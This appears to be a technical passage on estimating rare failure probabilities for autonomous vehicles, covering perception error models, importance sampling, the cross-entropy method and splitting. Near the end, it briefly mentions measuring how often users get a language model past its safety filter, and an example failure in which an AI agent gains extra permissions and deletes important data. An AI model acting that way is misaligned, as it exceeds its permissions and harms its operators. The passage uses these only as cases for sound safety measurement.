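Piazzoni and colleagues fitted separate error models to Apollo's output from the front camera alone, from lidar alone, and from camera, lidar and radar together. They then ran Apollo's driving software with each model in SVL, an open-source driving simulator, 500 times per scenario. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they considered as serious as a collision.

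| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian-only one because Apollo drove more slowly when there were two obstacles. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is below about 0.6%, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding a camera and radar to the lidar makes the car safer.

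The camera setup failed because it put the crossing pedestrian in the wrong place, so Apollo did not predict the collision. Detection rates would not have predicted these results. The camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did, and its detection rate straight ahead fell more slowly with distance than theirs.

Researchers usually grade perception software with scores such as mean average precision, which summarises how well the software detects objects across a dataset. These scores give the same weight to a parked car behind the vehicle as to a pedestrian in front of it, and to ten scattered misses as to ten in a row. They also don't reflect how the driving software acts on the output.

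*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study with error models set by hand, shows how much the driving task matters. Apollo followed another vehicle while the error model made that vehicle disappear at random. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

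Frequent brief errors were dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing the road. The researchers let Apollo detect the pedestrian in every frame but made it sometimes lose track and mistake the pedestrian for a new object. As the chance of this approached one half per frame, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The researchers compare this to a fatal 2018 accident in which an experimental automated car hit a pedestrian crossing the road. When the pedestrian stood still in the road, Apollo failed even with little or no perception error, which suggests a fault in the driving software.

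Position errors had little effect on safety in the 2020 tests with a crossing pedestrian, but in the 2023 tests they caused the camera setup to fail in the same kind of scenario. The two studies used different versions of Apollo and different error models. An error size that was harmless in one system may therefore be harmful in another.

### Hazardous error patterns

Another approach works backwards from a crash to the errors that could cause it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, call the result a hazardous error pattern, which describes the timing and size of errors that can lead to dangerous behaviour. STEAM is their model of how such errors cause harm, and MoSAFE is their method for finding the patterns.

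The main example is again a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car starts 117.5 metres away at 15 metres per second and brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, to stop five metres short of the vehicle. This takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames a second. Whenever perception misses the vehicle, the car stops braking and may accelerate. Once perception detects the vehicle again, the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared to make up for the lost braking time.

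Interruptions must total at least 1.97 seconds to cause a collision, so fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames can't cause one. In this model, an interruption does the most harm late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 metres per second and is eight metres away. An interruption near the start does less harm because the car still has room to brake harder.

The researchers state, as a theorem, that one well-timed interruption is always at least as dangerous as several shorter ones with the same total length. For example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 metres per second, and a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can cause the same impact. The engineer can therefore count misses without examining every possible arrangement. The tracker doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it can hide misses but never adds any.

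Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a real driving system running in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to that system, it predicted that up to 16 missed frames would be safe if the car had already detected the vehicle. They then deleted the vehicle for a run of consecutive frames at the most dangerous moment, 100 times for each length:

| Consecutive missed frames | Runs ending in a collision |
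|---|---|
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during a gap, which the real software did not do. The paper proposes limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in the 56 frames of this approach. That threshold is less secure than the predicted one, because 100 runs without a collision at 23 frames are still consistent with a collision probability of up to 3%. The choice of threshold also affects the estimate. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, gaps of at least 17 frames are about twice as common as gaps of at least 24.

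The engineer still has to estimate from recordings how often the pattern occurs in each set of conditions, then multiply by how often the car meets those conditions. The method also needs a readable list of objects between perception and driving. Some newer systems use neural networks from sensor to steering and pass along only internal numbers, so the engineer has no list in which to count missed objects.

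### From missed detections to hours between crashes

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, offer a much simpler link between errors and crashes. A missed vehicle causes a collision only if the car is in a situation where the miss matters, so they multiply the two:

crashes per hour = severe misses per hour × probability of a dangerous situation

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by this rate. The estimate of the second factor for German motorways uses HighD, a dataset of 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. It counts a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead is slowing down or if the car would reach it within five seconds.

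| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five would therefore cause a crash. To average a million hours between severe crashes, roughly eight times as long as human drivers on German motorways, a car could have at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour.

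For the first factor, the researchers ran PointPillars, an academic lidar detector, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total, or 12.1 frames per hour. Multiplying by 0.199 gives about 2.4 crashes per hour, or roughly 0.4 hours between crashes. Human drivers on German motorways average 130,000 hours between severe accidents.

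Nobody would use that detector alone in a car, and Oboril and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration, but it shows how fragile such a figure can be. They counted every missed frame as a separate error and acknowledge that this treats one miss of 500 frames the same as 100 misses of five frames. Counting the 17 missed frames as three misses gives 2.3 hours between crashes. Three events are also very few, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8.

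The multiplication also assumes that misses and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy rain can both hide a vehicle and make traffic brake suddenly, and the true crash rate is then higher than the product.

Even if its assumptions hold perfectly, the method saves little testing. By the rule of three, showing that severe misses occur at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour takes 600,000 hours of labelled recordings without a severe miss, and the whole nuScenes dataset contains about five and a half hours. Showing the crash rate directly would take 3 million hours, only five times as many.

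### Models with memory and generative models

More recent error models describe time and groups of objects in more detail. Yan, Zhang and colleagues' *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models objects that can disappear or reappear at any instant, not only at fixed frames, and includes random measurement noise. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a bounded bias.

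These models are simple enough for mathematical proofs. Yan and colleagues derive conditions under which the average squared error in, say, the distance to the car ahead stays below a limit M. This bound is useful for designing a controller but is weak evidence about rare crashes, because it implies only that the probability of an error larger than d is at most M/d². If M is 1 square metre, the probability of an error larger than 10 metres is at most 1%, though the true probability may be far lower.

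Generative models learn to produce realistic errors without a formula for each type. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) trains a neural network to imitate three camera-based detectors. The network takes the true scene, a map and random numbers, and produces a list of all perceived objects. Because it handles the objects together, it can report one car twice or misplace a whole group of cars in the same direction, which a model that treats each object separately cannot do.

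The researchers then searched for plausible error patterns that would make a driving planner crash, and raised its collision rate by up to 85%. As with other searches for failures, that percentage is not a failure probability. The network bases its errors on the current scene and does not use earlier errors, so it cannot directly learn how long a missed detection lasts.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a generative model that produces whole sequences of observation errors leading to failures at a simulated four-way junction. Engineers can use these to learn what a dangerous sequence looks like, but they need recordings from real sensors to find out how often one occurs.

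### What the recordings leave out

A fitted model can't contain an effect that is missing from its data or its categories. Piazzoni and colleagues' 2023 model has no category for weather, so it applies the same miss rates in sunshine and in a storm. Adding weather would multiply the number of cells, and detection can depend on combinations of conditions. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a simulated car approached a stop sign partly hidden by a parked ambulance on a rainy night, and detected the sign too late to react safely. Labelled recordings of that combination will be rare, and smoothing would estimate its miss rate from easier conditions.

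Error models also commonly omit false detections. Piazzoni and colleagues' model only alters objects that exist, and Zhu and Feng left false detections out partly because they are rarer than misses. The difference was small in their nuScenes data, which contained 2.65 false detections and 3.30 misses per frame. The omission may be acceptable on motorways. Oboril and colleagues calculated that a one-second false alarm at 130 km/h causes a severe crash only if another vehicle is following within 20 metres. Elsewhere, the omission could hide a risk. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a nonexistent object persisted for 24 frames.

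Recordings can also differ from the conditions in which the car will operate. A model fitted to data from Boston and Singapore may be wrong for a city with different vehicles, road markings or winters. An automated car that follows other vehicles more closely than the recorded drivers did will spend more time in situations with few recorded examples.

Finally, an error model fitted to one version of the perception network may not hold for the next. An update can raise the average detection rate while introducing new kinds of misses, which the old error model will not contain. The engineer can reuse the labelled recordings but must run the new network on them and fit the error model again. Changing the sensor may also require new recordings.

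### Checking the model on held-out drives

The usual way to check an error model is to fit it to part of the recordings and compare the errors it generates with the real errors in the rest. The held-out part should consist of whole drives rather than random frames. Consecutive frames of the same parked lorry are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both sets and make the model look better than it is.

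The comparison should include the lengths of gaps and the number of misses in each approach, since the average miss rate can be right when both are wrong. Another test is whether the model predicts later errors. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) fits a model to the first 180 seconds of simulated driving and compares its predicted number of errors in the next 20 seconds with the actual number. This tests the model's memory over a short period, but not its performance on a new road or in new weather.

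Piazzoni and colleagues set the stricter standard that the car should behave the same way with the error model as with its real sensors and perception software. Checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests, so they suggest comparing the size and distribution of the errors instead, which they concede is arguably less effective.

An error model can have a good average score and still model rare errors badly. Zhu and Feng's model, which predicts which vehicles a lidar detector will miss, scored 0.86 on held-out nuScenes data and 0.94 on simulated data. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen detected vehicle above a randomly chosen missed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model could rank every pair correctly and still give miss probabilities ten times too low, or predict isolated misses when real misses occur in long runs.

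The held-out data may not contain the worst errors. The nuScenes validation set has only 50 minutes of driving, and *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that this is too short to measure even a rate of one false alarm per hour. Suppose a detector is blind to the vehicle ahead in one encounter in 10,000. A held-out set of 150 encounters then has a 98.5% chance of containing no case of blindness. If it contains none, an error model that leaves out blindness would pass the test, although the 150 encounters show only that the probability of blindness is below about 2% per encounter.

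Position errors have the same problem. A bell curve fitted to thousands of ordinary errors puts the chance of one beyond five standard deviations at less than one in a million. If the true chance is one in 10,000, a check on 1,000 held-out detections will probably contain no such error. A simulation using the curve will then produce these errors less than a hundredth as often as they really occur.

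## Importance sampling: making failures common and correcting for it

An engineer who simulates with an error model knows the probability of every mistake the simulation draws. The engineer can therefore make mistakes far more common than they really are, so that many runs fail, and then correct the estimate for the change. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and the altered distribution the proposal distribution.

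### The weighted estimator

Let d(x) be the probability of run x in the ordinary simulation and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability p is the total probability of all failing runs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

p = Σ d(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [d(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The second sum is an average over runs drawn from the proposal, in which each failing run counts as d(x)/q(x) of a failure instead of one. This ratio is the importance weight, w(x). If the proposal makes a run a thousand times more likely, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate from N runs is therefore:

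estimate of p = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

The estimate's expected value is exactly p for any N, provided the proposal gives every possible failing run a probability above zero. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) includes this condition in the definition. If the proposal can never draw some failure, the estimate is too low on average by that failure's probability. Safe runs add nothing to the sum, so the proposal may leave them out.

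Delecki and colleagues point out that the terms for the physics and the system's own behaviour appear in both d(x) and q(x), so they cancel. The weight is then the product of the ratios for the random inputs that the engineer altered, one for each time step, and the engineer can compute it without knowing the probability of everything that happens in a run.

### Five missed frames

Suppose a car crashes only if its detector misses a stopped vehicle in all of five critical frames, and the misses are independent, each with probability 0.01. Then the crash probability is p = 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, and plain Monte Carlo needs 10¹² runs for a relative error of 10%.

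If the detector instead misses half the time, one run in 32 crashes, and each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻¹⁰, the correct crash probability. Since every crash has the same weight, the only uncertainty is in how many runs crash, and the relative error for N runs is √(31/N). About 3,100 runs, of which roughly 97 crash, reduce it to 10%.

Other miss rates also give the right answer on average, but at very different cost:

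| Miss rate in the simulation | Share of runs that crash | Weight of each crash | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the true rate) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 69 |
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

The last row is the ideal proposal for this problem. In general, the ideal proposal draws only failing runs, and draws them in the same proportions as they really occur:

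q*(x) = d(x) I(x) / p

Every run then has weight p, so a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula contains p, the number the engineer is trying to find, and drawing from q* requires knowing in advance which runs fail. The five-miss example is easy because only one sequence of detections leads to a crash. With a real system, the engineer has to learn an approximation to q* from simulations.

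### The cross-entropy method

A common way to learn the approximation is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in 1997. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, present it as a tool for optimisation as well as for rare events. The engineer chooses a family of proposals with adjustable settings, such as the miss rate, and a score for how close each run came to failure. The method then repeats four steps:

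1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal.
2. Rank them by closeness to failure.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous few per cent of the runs meet.
4. Refit the proposal to those runs, giving each its importance weight.

As the proposal improves, the threshold tightens until it reaches the real definition of failure. The engineer then draws a new batch from the final proposal and computes the weighted estimate. The temporary threshold is needed because the first batch usually contains no failures to fit the proposal to.

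In the five-miss example, the score can be the number of missed frames. With 1,000 runs per round and a threshold set by the most dangerous 1%, the expected course is:

| Round | Miss rate | Threshold | Runs that meet it | Refitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 miss | 49 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 3 misses | 61 | 0.601 |
| 3 | 0.601 | 5 misses | 78 | 1 |

More than 1% of runs can meet the threshold because many have the same score. After 3,000 runs the method has found the ideal proposal, though no run in the first round came near a crash. A threshold set by the most dangerous 10% would not have worked, because about 95% of first-round runs have no misses. The threshold would have been zero misses, and the refitted miss rate would have stayed at 0.01.

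### Innes and Ramamoorthy's braking study

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies a version of this method to YOLO-v3, a neural network that detects objects in an image in a single pass. The detector was trained on KITTI, a public collection of labelled traffic photographs.

A perception error model replaced the detector. This small neural network, trained on 37,498 labelled obstacles, takes an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion and estimates the probability that YOLO detects it. On held-out data, it gave a detected obstacle a higher probability than a missed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It did not model false detections.

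The test ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car followed another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind it, for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. The car in front then braked abruptly. The following car made an emergency stop if it detected an obstacle within 10 metres, and detection was the only random part of the test. A gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash. The gap was measured from the camera behind the windscreen, so 2 metres left little or no room in front of the bonnet.

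The proposal was another small network, which set the detection probability from the distance between the cars. It trained for ten rounds of 100 runs, and a final 100 runs gave the estimate. For comparison, Innes and Ramamoorthy tried plain Monte Carlo and a naive proposal in which the detector missed half the time at every distance. They repeated each method ten times:

| Method | Runs in the final estimate | Crashes | Estimated probability | Standard error |
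|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Naive proposal | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 18% |
| Naive proposal | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 45% |
| Adaptive proposal | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 76% |

The naive proposal's estimate is 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one, even though the proposal produced plenty of crashes and had the smallest standard error of the three with 100 runs. An engineer who saw only that row might wrongly think its estimate was the most reliable.

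Checking either estimate with plain Monte Carlo is impractical because it would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs, or three billion years of simulated driving. But the paper's figures rule out the naive estimates. Under the error model, the average log-probability of the adaptive method's crashes corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ per crash. At least one of those crashes must be at least that likely, and the total crash probability cannot be smaller than the probability of a single crash. The true crash probability for this simulation is therefore at least about 10⁻¹⁸, and the naive estimates are too low by a factor of at least 10²⁵.

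The adaptive estimate is much better supported, but with an error of 76% it gives little more than the order of magnitude. Innes and Ramamoorthy also trained proposals with two other measures of closeness to a crash, and obtained 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. All three measures depend only on distance, so the estimates could agree even if all the proposals rarely drew some kind of crash.

The error model generates each miss independently of earlier ones, which may make long gaps in detection far too rare, so none of these numbers is a reliable estimate of a real car's crash probability.

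### Why weights collapse over long runs

The naive proposal failed because it made the detector worse in every frame, including those where a miss was harmless. To see how much damage this does, suppose the run in the five-miss example has 100 frames, only the last five matter, and the detector misses half the time throughout.

Each of the 95 harmless frames now multiplies the weight by 0.02 if the detector misses and by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 if it does not. These factors average exactly 1, so the estimator is still unbiased, but its variance depends on their squares, which average 1.96. The number of runs needed for 10% error therefore grows by a factor of 1.96 for each harmless frame, from about 3,000 to 2 × 10³¹, compared with 10¹² for plain Monte Carlo.

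The engineer's estimate would be far too low. In a typical run the detector misses about half of the harmless frames, which multiplies the weight by roughly 10⁻⁶⁷. Nearly all of the real crash probability lies in runs with few or no harmless misses, but the proposal produces a run with none only once in 4 × 10²⁸. The sample therefore almost never includes the few enormous weights that would raise the average to 10⁻¹⁰. The variance estimate comes from the same sample, so it excludes these weights too.

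Innes and Ramamoorthy's adaptive proposal avoided most of this by keeping the original detection rate of 98% to 99.9% at long distances and lowering it only as the cars approached the distance at which a failure to brake would cause a crash.

The same collapse can occur when training such a proposal, because one run with a huge weight can dominate the refitting step. They therefore raised each weight to the power 0.1 during training. Weights of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ become 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁴, so the second run still has some influence. The final estimate used the full weights, so this smoothing could make the proposal worse but could not bias the estimate.

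### Failures that the proposal misses

An estimate can be far too low even when the weights show no sign of a problem. Suppose each run has one random input that follows a standard normal distribution, such as a side wind measured in standard deviations, and the vehicle fails if the input is above 4 or below −4. The failure probability is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, half from each side.

An engineer who knows only about the upper failures might centre the proposal at 4. With 10,000 runs, the estimate will be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an estimated relative error of about 2%, but the actual error is 50%. The estimator is unbiased in theory because the proposal gives the lower failures a probability above zero, but the proposal generates one only about once in 10¹⁵ runs.

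The missing part can also be much larger than the part the engineer found. If the vehicle failed below −2 instead of −4, the true probability would be 0.023, but the same simulation would still give 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 700 times too low. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that as failures become rarer, the true error grows exponentially while the error the engineer measures is likely to remain modest.

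The cross-entropy method can itself produce this situation. In one of Delecki and colleagues' tests, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright against random pushes, and the pendulum could fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 runs, its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5%, so repeating the experiment would have made an engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

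### Checking an estimate

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted runs the sample is worth:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the actual number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random length, planned to take 15 days. To estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days, Owen made every task four times as long on average. With 10,000 runs, the effective sample size was only 4.9, and one run had 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,500 and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of about 1%.

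A low effective sample size shows that something is wrong, but a high one does not show that the estimate is right. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why by splitting the squared relative error into two parts:

squared relative error = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of runs that fail under the proposal, and D measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different failures. D is zero in the original five-miss example, because only one sequence fails, but about 6 × 10²⁷ with 95 harmless frames. The engineer can measure r easily, but D depends most on the failures that the proposal draws too rarely, so a sample will underestimate D most when coverage is worst.

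Other checks can catch some of these errors:

- Increase the number of runs. A sound estimate should settle down, but Innes and Ramamoorthy's naive estimate rose 18,000-fold when they went from 100 runs to 1,000.
- Start the search from different places, or use a different family of proposals, and see whether the answers agree.
- Run some plain Monte Carlo as well. In the side-wind example with failures below −2, a hundred ordinary runs would contain about two failures, which is impossible to reconcile with 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

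A defensive mixture builds the last check into the proposal distribution. The engineer draws, say, a tenth of the runs from the ordinary simulation and computes every weight from the combined distribution. Since that distribution gives each run at least a tenth of its ordinary probability, no weight can exceed 10. At worst, the method then needs about ten times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. It still won't find failures that the rest of the proposal misses if they are too rare to appear in the ordinary runs.

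The choice between ordinary and altered inputs has to apply to a whole run. If the engineer mixes the distributions separately at each step, the ratios multiply, so even a limit of 2 on each step's ratio allows a total weight of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, after 100 steps.

### An upper bound instead of an estimate

An estimate that may be too low is more dangerous for a safety decision than one that is too high. Arief and colleagues therefore designed their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, to estimate an upper bound on p.

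It assumes that if a run fails, any run in which every input is at least as extreme also fails. Suppose the inputs are a detection delay and the car's speed. If the car is safe with a delay of half a second at 20 metres per second, it is also safe with any shorter delay at any lower speed. Each safe run therefore rules out failure in a box of milder conditions. Failures can occur only outside these boxes, so the total probability of the conditions outside them is an upper bound on p.

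The boxes' jagged outline makes the area hard to sample. The method trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. This gives a simpler boundary that is still cautious. An optimisation algorithm then searches along the boundary for its "dominating points", each the most likely potential failure in its part of the region. The proposal is a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each point, so that it covers every part of the region.

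In a two-input test with two separate groups of failures, the simplest cross-entropy method found only one group. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported error was below 5% in most settings. A splitting method, which approaches failure in stages, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The new upper bound stayed above the true value throughout, even though its training runs came from the cross-entropy method that had missed half of the failures.

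The researchers also tested a simple car-following controller behind a human driver whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds for a minute. The neural network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. The simple cross-entropy and splitting methods again gave stable estimates, but these were probably too low, because two more flexible methods gave higher ones.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme inputs, which can fail in simulation loops. In Stroeve's encounter with the late crew, for example, the method would have wrongly treated the dangerous slow response as safe because the run with no response was safe. The proof also assumes that inputs follow a bell curve, though the researchers expect the method to extend to some other distributions.

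### From whole-car tests to learned proposals

Engineers have used adaptive importance sampling on vehicles for about twenty years. Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen proposed it for driver-assistance systems in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2006). In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system, including a neural network that steered from rendered camera images. They simulated the system on a two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway with five other vehicles.

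They varied the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, together with 404 parameters of the neural network that imitated human drivers. Under the learned proposal, other vehicles boxed in the automated car, and those behind it were about 20% faster. With so many inputs, the weights could easily have collapsed, so the researchers limited the shift in each network parameter's average to 0.01. This limit also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human.

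Because of this caution, importance sampling produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo. The rarest event in the test of a lidar-based system was a time-to-collision below 0.14 seconds. With 100,000 weighted runs, its estimated probability was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per run, with an error of 45%. The same number of plain runs gave the same estimate with an error of 71%. Importance sampling brought no improvement for the more common event of a time-to-collision below 0.20 seconds.

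Delecki and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose a disturbance at every step, based on the system's current state, instead of choosing a scenario at the start. The network learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it covered falls to both sides. They also replaced the sharp line between safe and failed runs with a gradual transition, so that near misses could guide the training.

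The table shows the average error in the estimated probability, with its variation over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. A minus sign means the estimate was too low.

| System | Probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
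| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

Each reference value came from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which gives the reference value an error of 7%. The new method matched it as closely as this test could measure. It's unclear whether the method would be as accurate for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, where computing a reference this way would take too many runs.

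Other methods use normalizing flows, neural networks that turn a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution and can be run backwards. Running the network backwards lets us compute the exact probability density of each sample, which importance weights require. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow on ordinary simulations and then searches for failures in the flow's bell-curve input space, where separate groups of failures are easier to reach.

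The results were mixed. For a racing car drifting round a corner, the cross-entropy method's estimates with the flow were 4% too low and varied by about 1% between trials. Without the flow, they were nearly right on average but varied by 66%. For an F-16 avoiding the ground, the flow-based estimates were 61% too low but varied by only 0.1% over 20 trials. Part of that error may arise because the method approximates the failure region with ellipsoids. The F-16 failures were also fairly common, at 0.43% of runs, so 300,000 plain runs, as many as the samples used in the search, would have estimated their probability to within about 3%.

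Later flow methods try to prevent missed failures directly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains several proposals together and penalises overlap, which pushes them towards different groups of failures. It also adds a broad defensive component during training. Most of this work still uses simplified systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used learned importance sampling to find failures in a commercial automated lorry, and reports that researchers had previously tried it only on simpler academic driving software.

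The long-run problem is extreme for language models, because a model draws each word or word fragment at random and the weight is a product over the whole text. Yang and colleagues use a modified copy of the model as the proposal, adjusting its parameters to make a chosen rare output more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. On events with known probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, such as the appearance of a particular word, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

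The training signal does not have to match the failure exactly. If the failure is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the researchers suggest rewarding the proposal for any delete command. Many of the resulting runs will be harmless, which wastes some computing. A signal that covered only one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal could rarely produce the other ways and the estimate would leave them out.

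## Splitting, searching and extrapolating when failures are very rare

Importance sampling makes dangerous inputs more common, and over a long run the weights that correct for this can become useless. Splitting needs no weights because it leaves every random input at its ordinary probability. The engineer estimates the probability of the rare event through a chain of more common steps towards it.

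### How splitting works

Suppose a car approaching a stopped vehicle normally stops about ten metres short, and the engineer measures danger by the smallest gap between the two during a run. Splitting then goes as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary runs and rank them by smallest gap.
2. Find the gap that the closest 100 runs went below, say eight metres. This is the first level. Discard the other 900 runs.
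3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again. Each copy starts at the moment the original first came within eight metres and continues with new random numbers.
4. Rank the new runs, set the next level where the closest 100 reached, and repeat until the level is a collision.

The fraction of runs that reach each level estimates the probability of getting that far from the level before. The product of the fractions estimates the collision probability:

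p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(collision | last level)

Six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, give a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. If the 1,000 runs at each level are independent, the squared relative error of each estimated fraction is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The squared errors add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is about 23%. Splitting reaches this precision with 6,000 runs, many of them partial, while plain Monte Carlo would need about 18 million.

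The advantage grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in failure probability adds one level instead of multiplying the number of runs by ten. For a probability of 10⁻⁹, nine levels of 1,500 runs give the same 23% error, while plain sampling would need 18 billion runs.

Restarting copies of a run midway works only if something random happens later in the run. If all the randomness is in the starting speeds and positions, every copy will be identical. Subset simulation, a form of splitting from structural engineering, handles this case. The engineer slightly alters the random inputs of a run that reached the current level, simulates the altered run, and keeps it only if it also reaches that level. A further acceptance rule, from Markov chain Monte Carlo, keeps the new runs in the proportions in which they would ordinarily occur.

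### What makes splitting fail

The calculation above depends on a good measure of danger. The smallest gap works well on an open road but poorly in a narrow street, where a car constantly passes within a metre of parked vehicles. Most runs kept at the early levels would be harmless passes, and the engineer would discard a run in which the car was still 30 metres from a child it had failed to detect. The estimate would still converge on the right answer with unlimited runs, but it could be far off with 1,000 per level.

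*SCARCE* replaces the hand-made measure with a learned one. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the measure is how close that list is to the lists for known failures. For misread handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with ordinary subset simulation. The researchers also estimated how often users get a language model past its safety filter. When at least one user in a thousand was hostile, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%.

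The measure that worked best for digits did worse for the language model, so an engineer can't assume that a measure that works for one system will work for another. The method also needs labelled examples of failure to start with, which an engineer testing a very reliable system may not have.

Another problem is that copies of one run are not independent, because they share everything up to the moment of copying. If each group of ten copies behaves almost like a single run, the later levels contain only about 100 independent runs each, and the error in the six-level example rises from 23% to nearly 70%. Repeating the whole procedure several times from the beginning will show how much the estimate varies.

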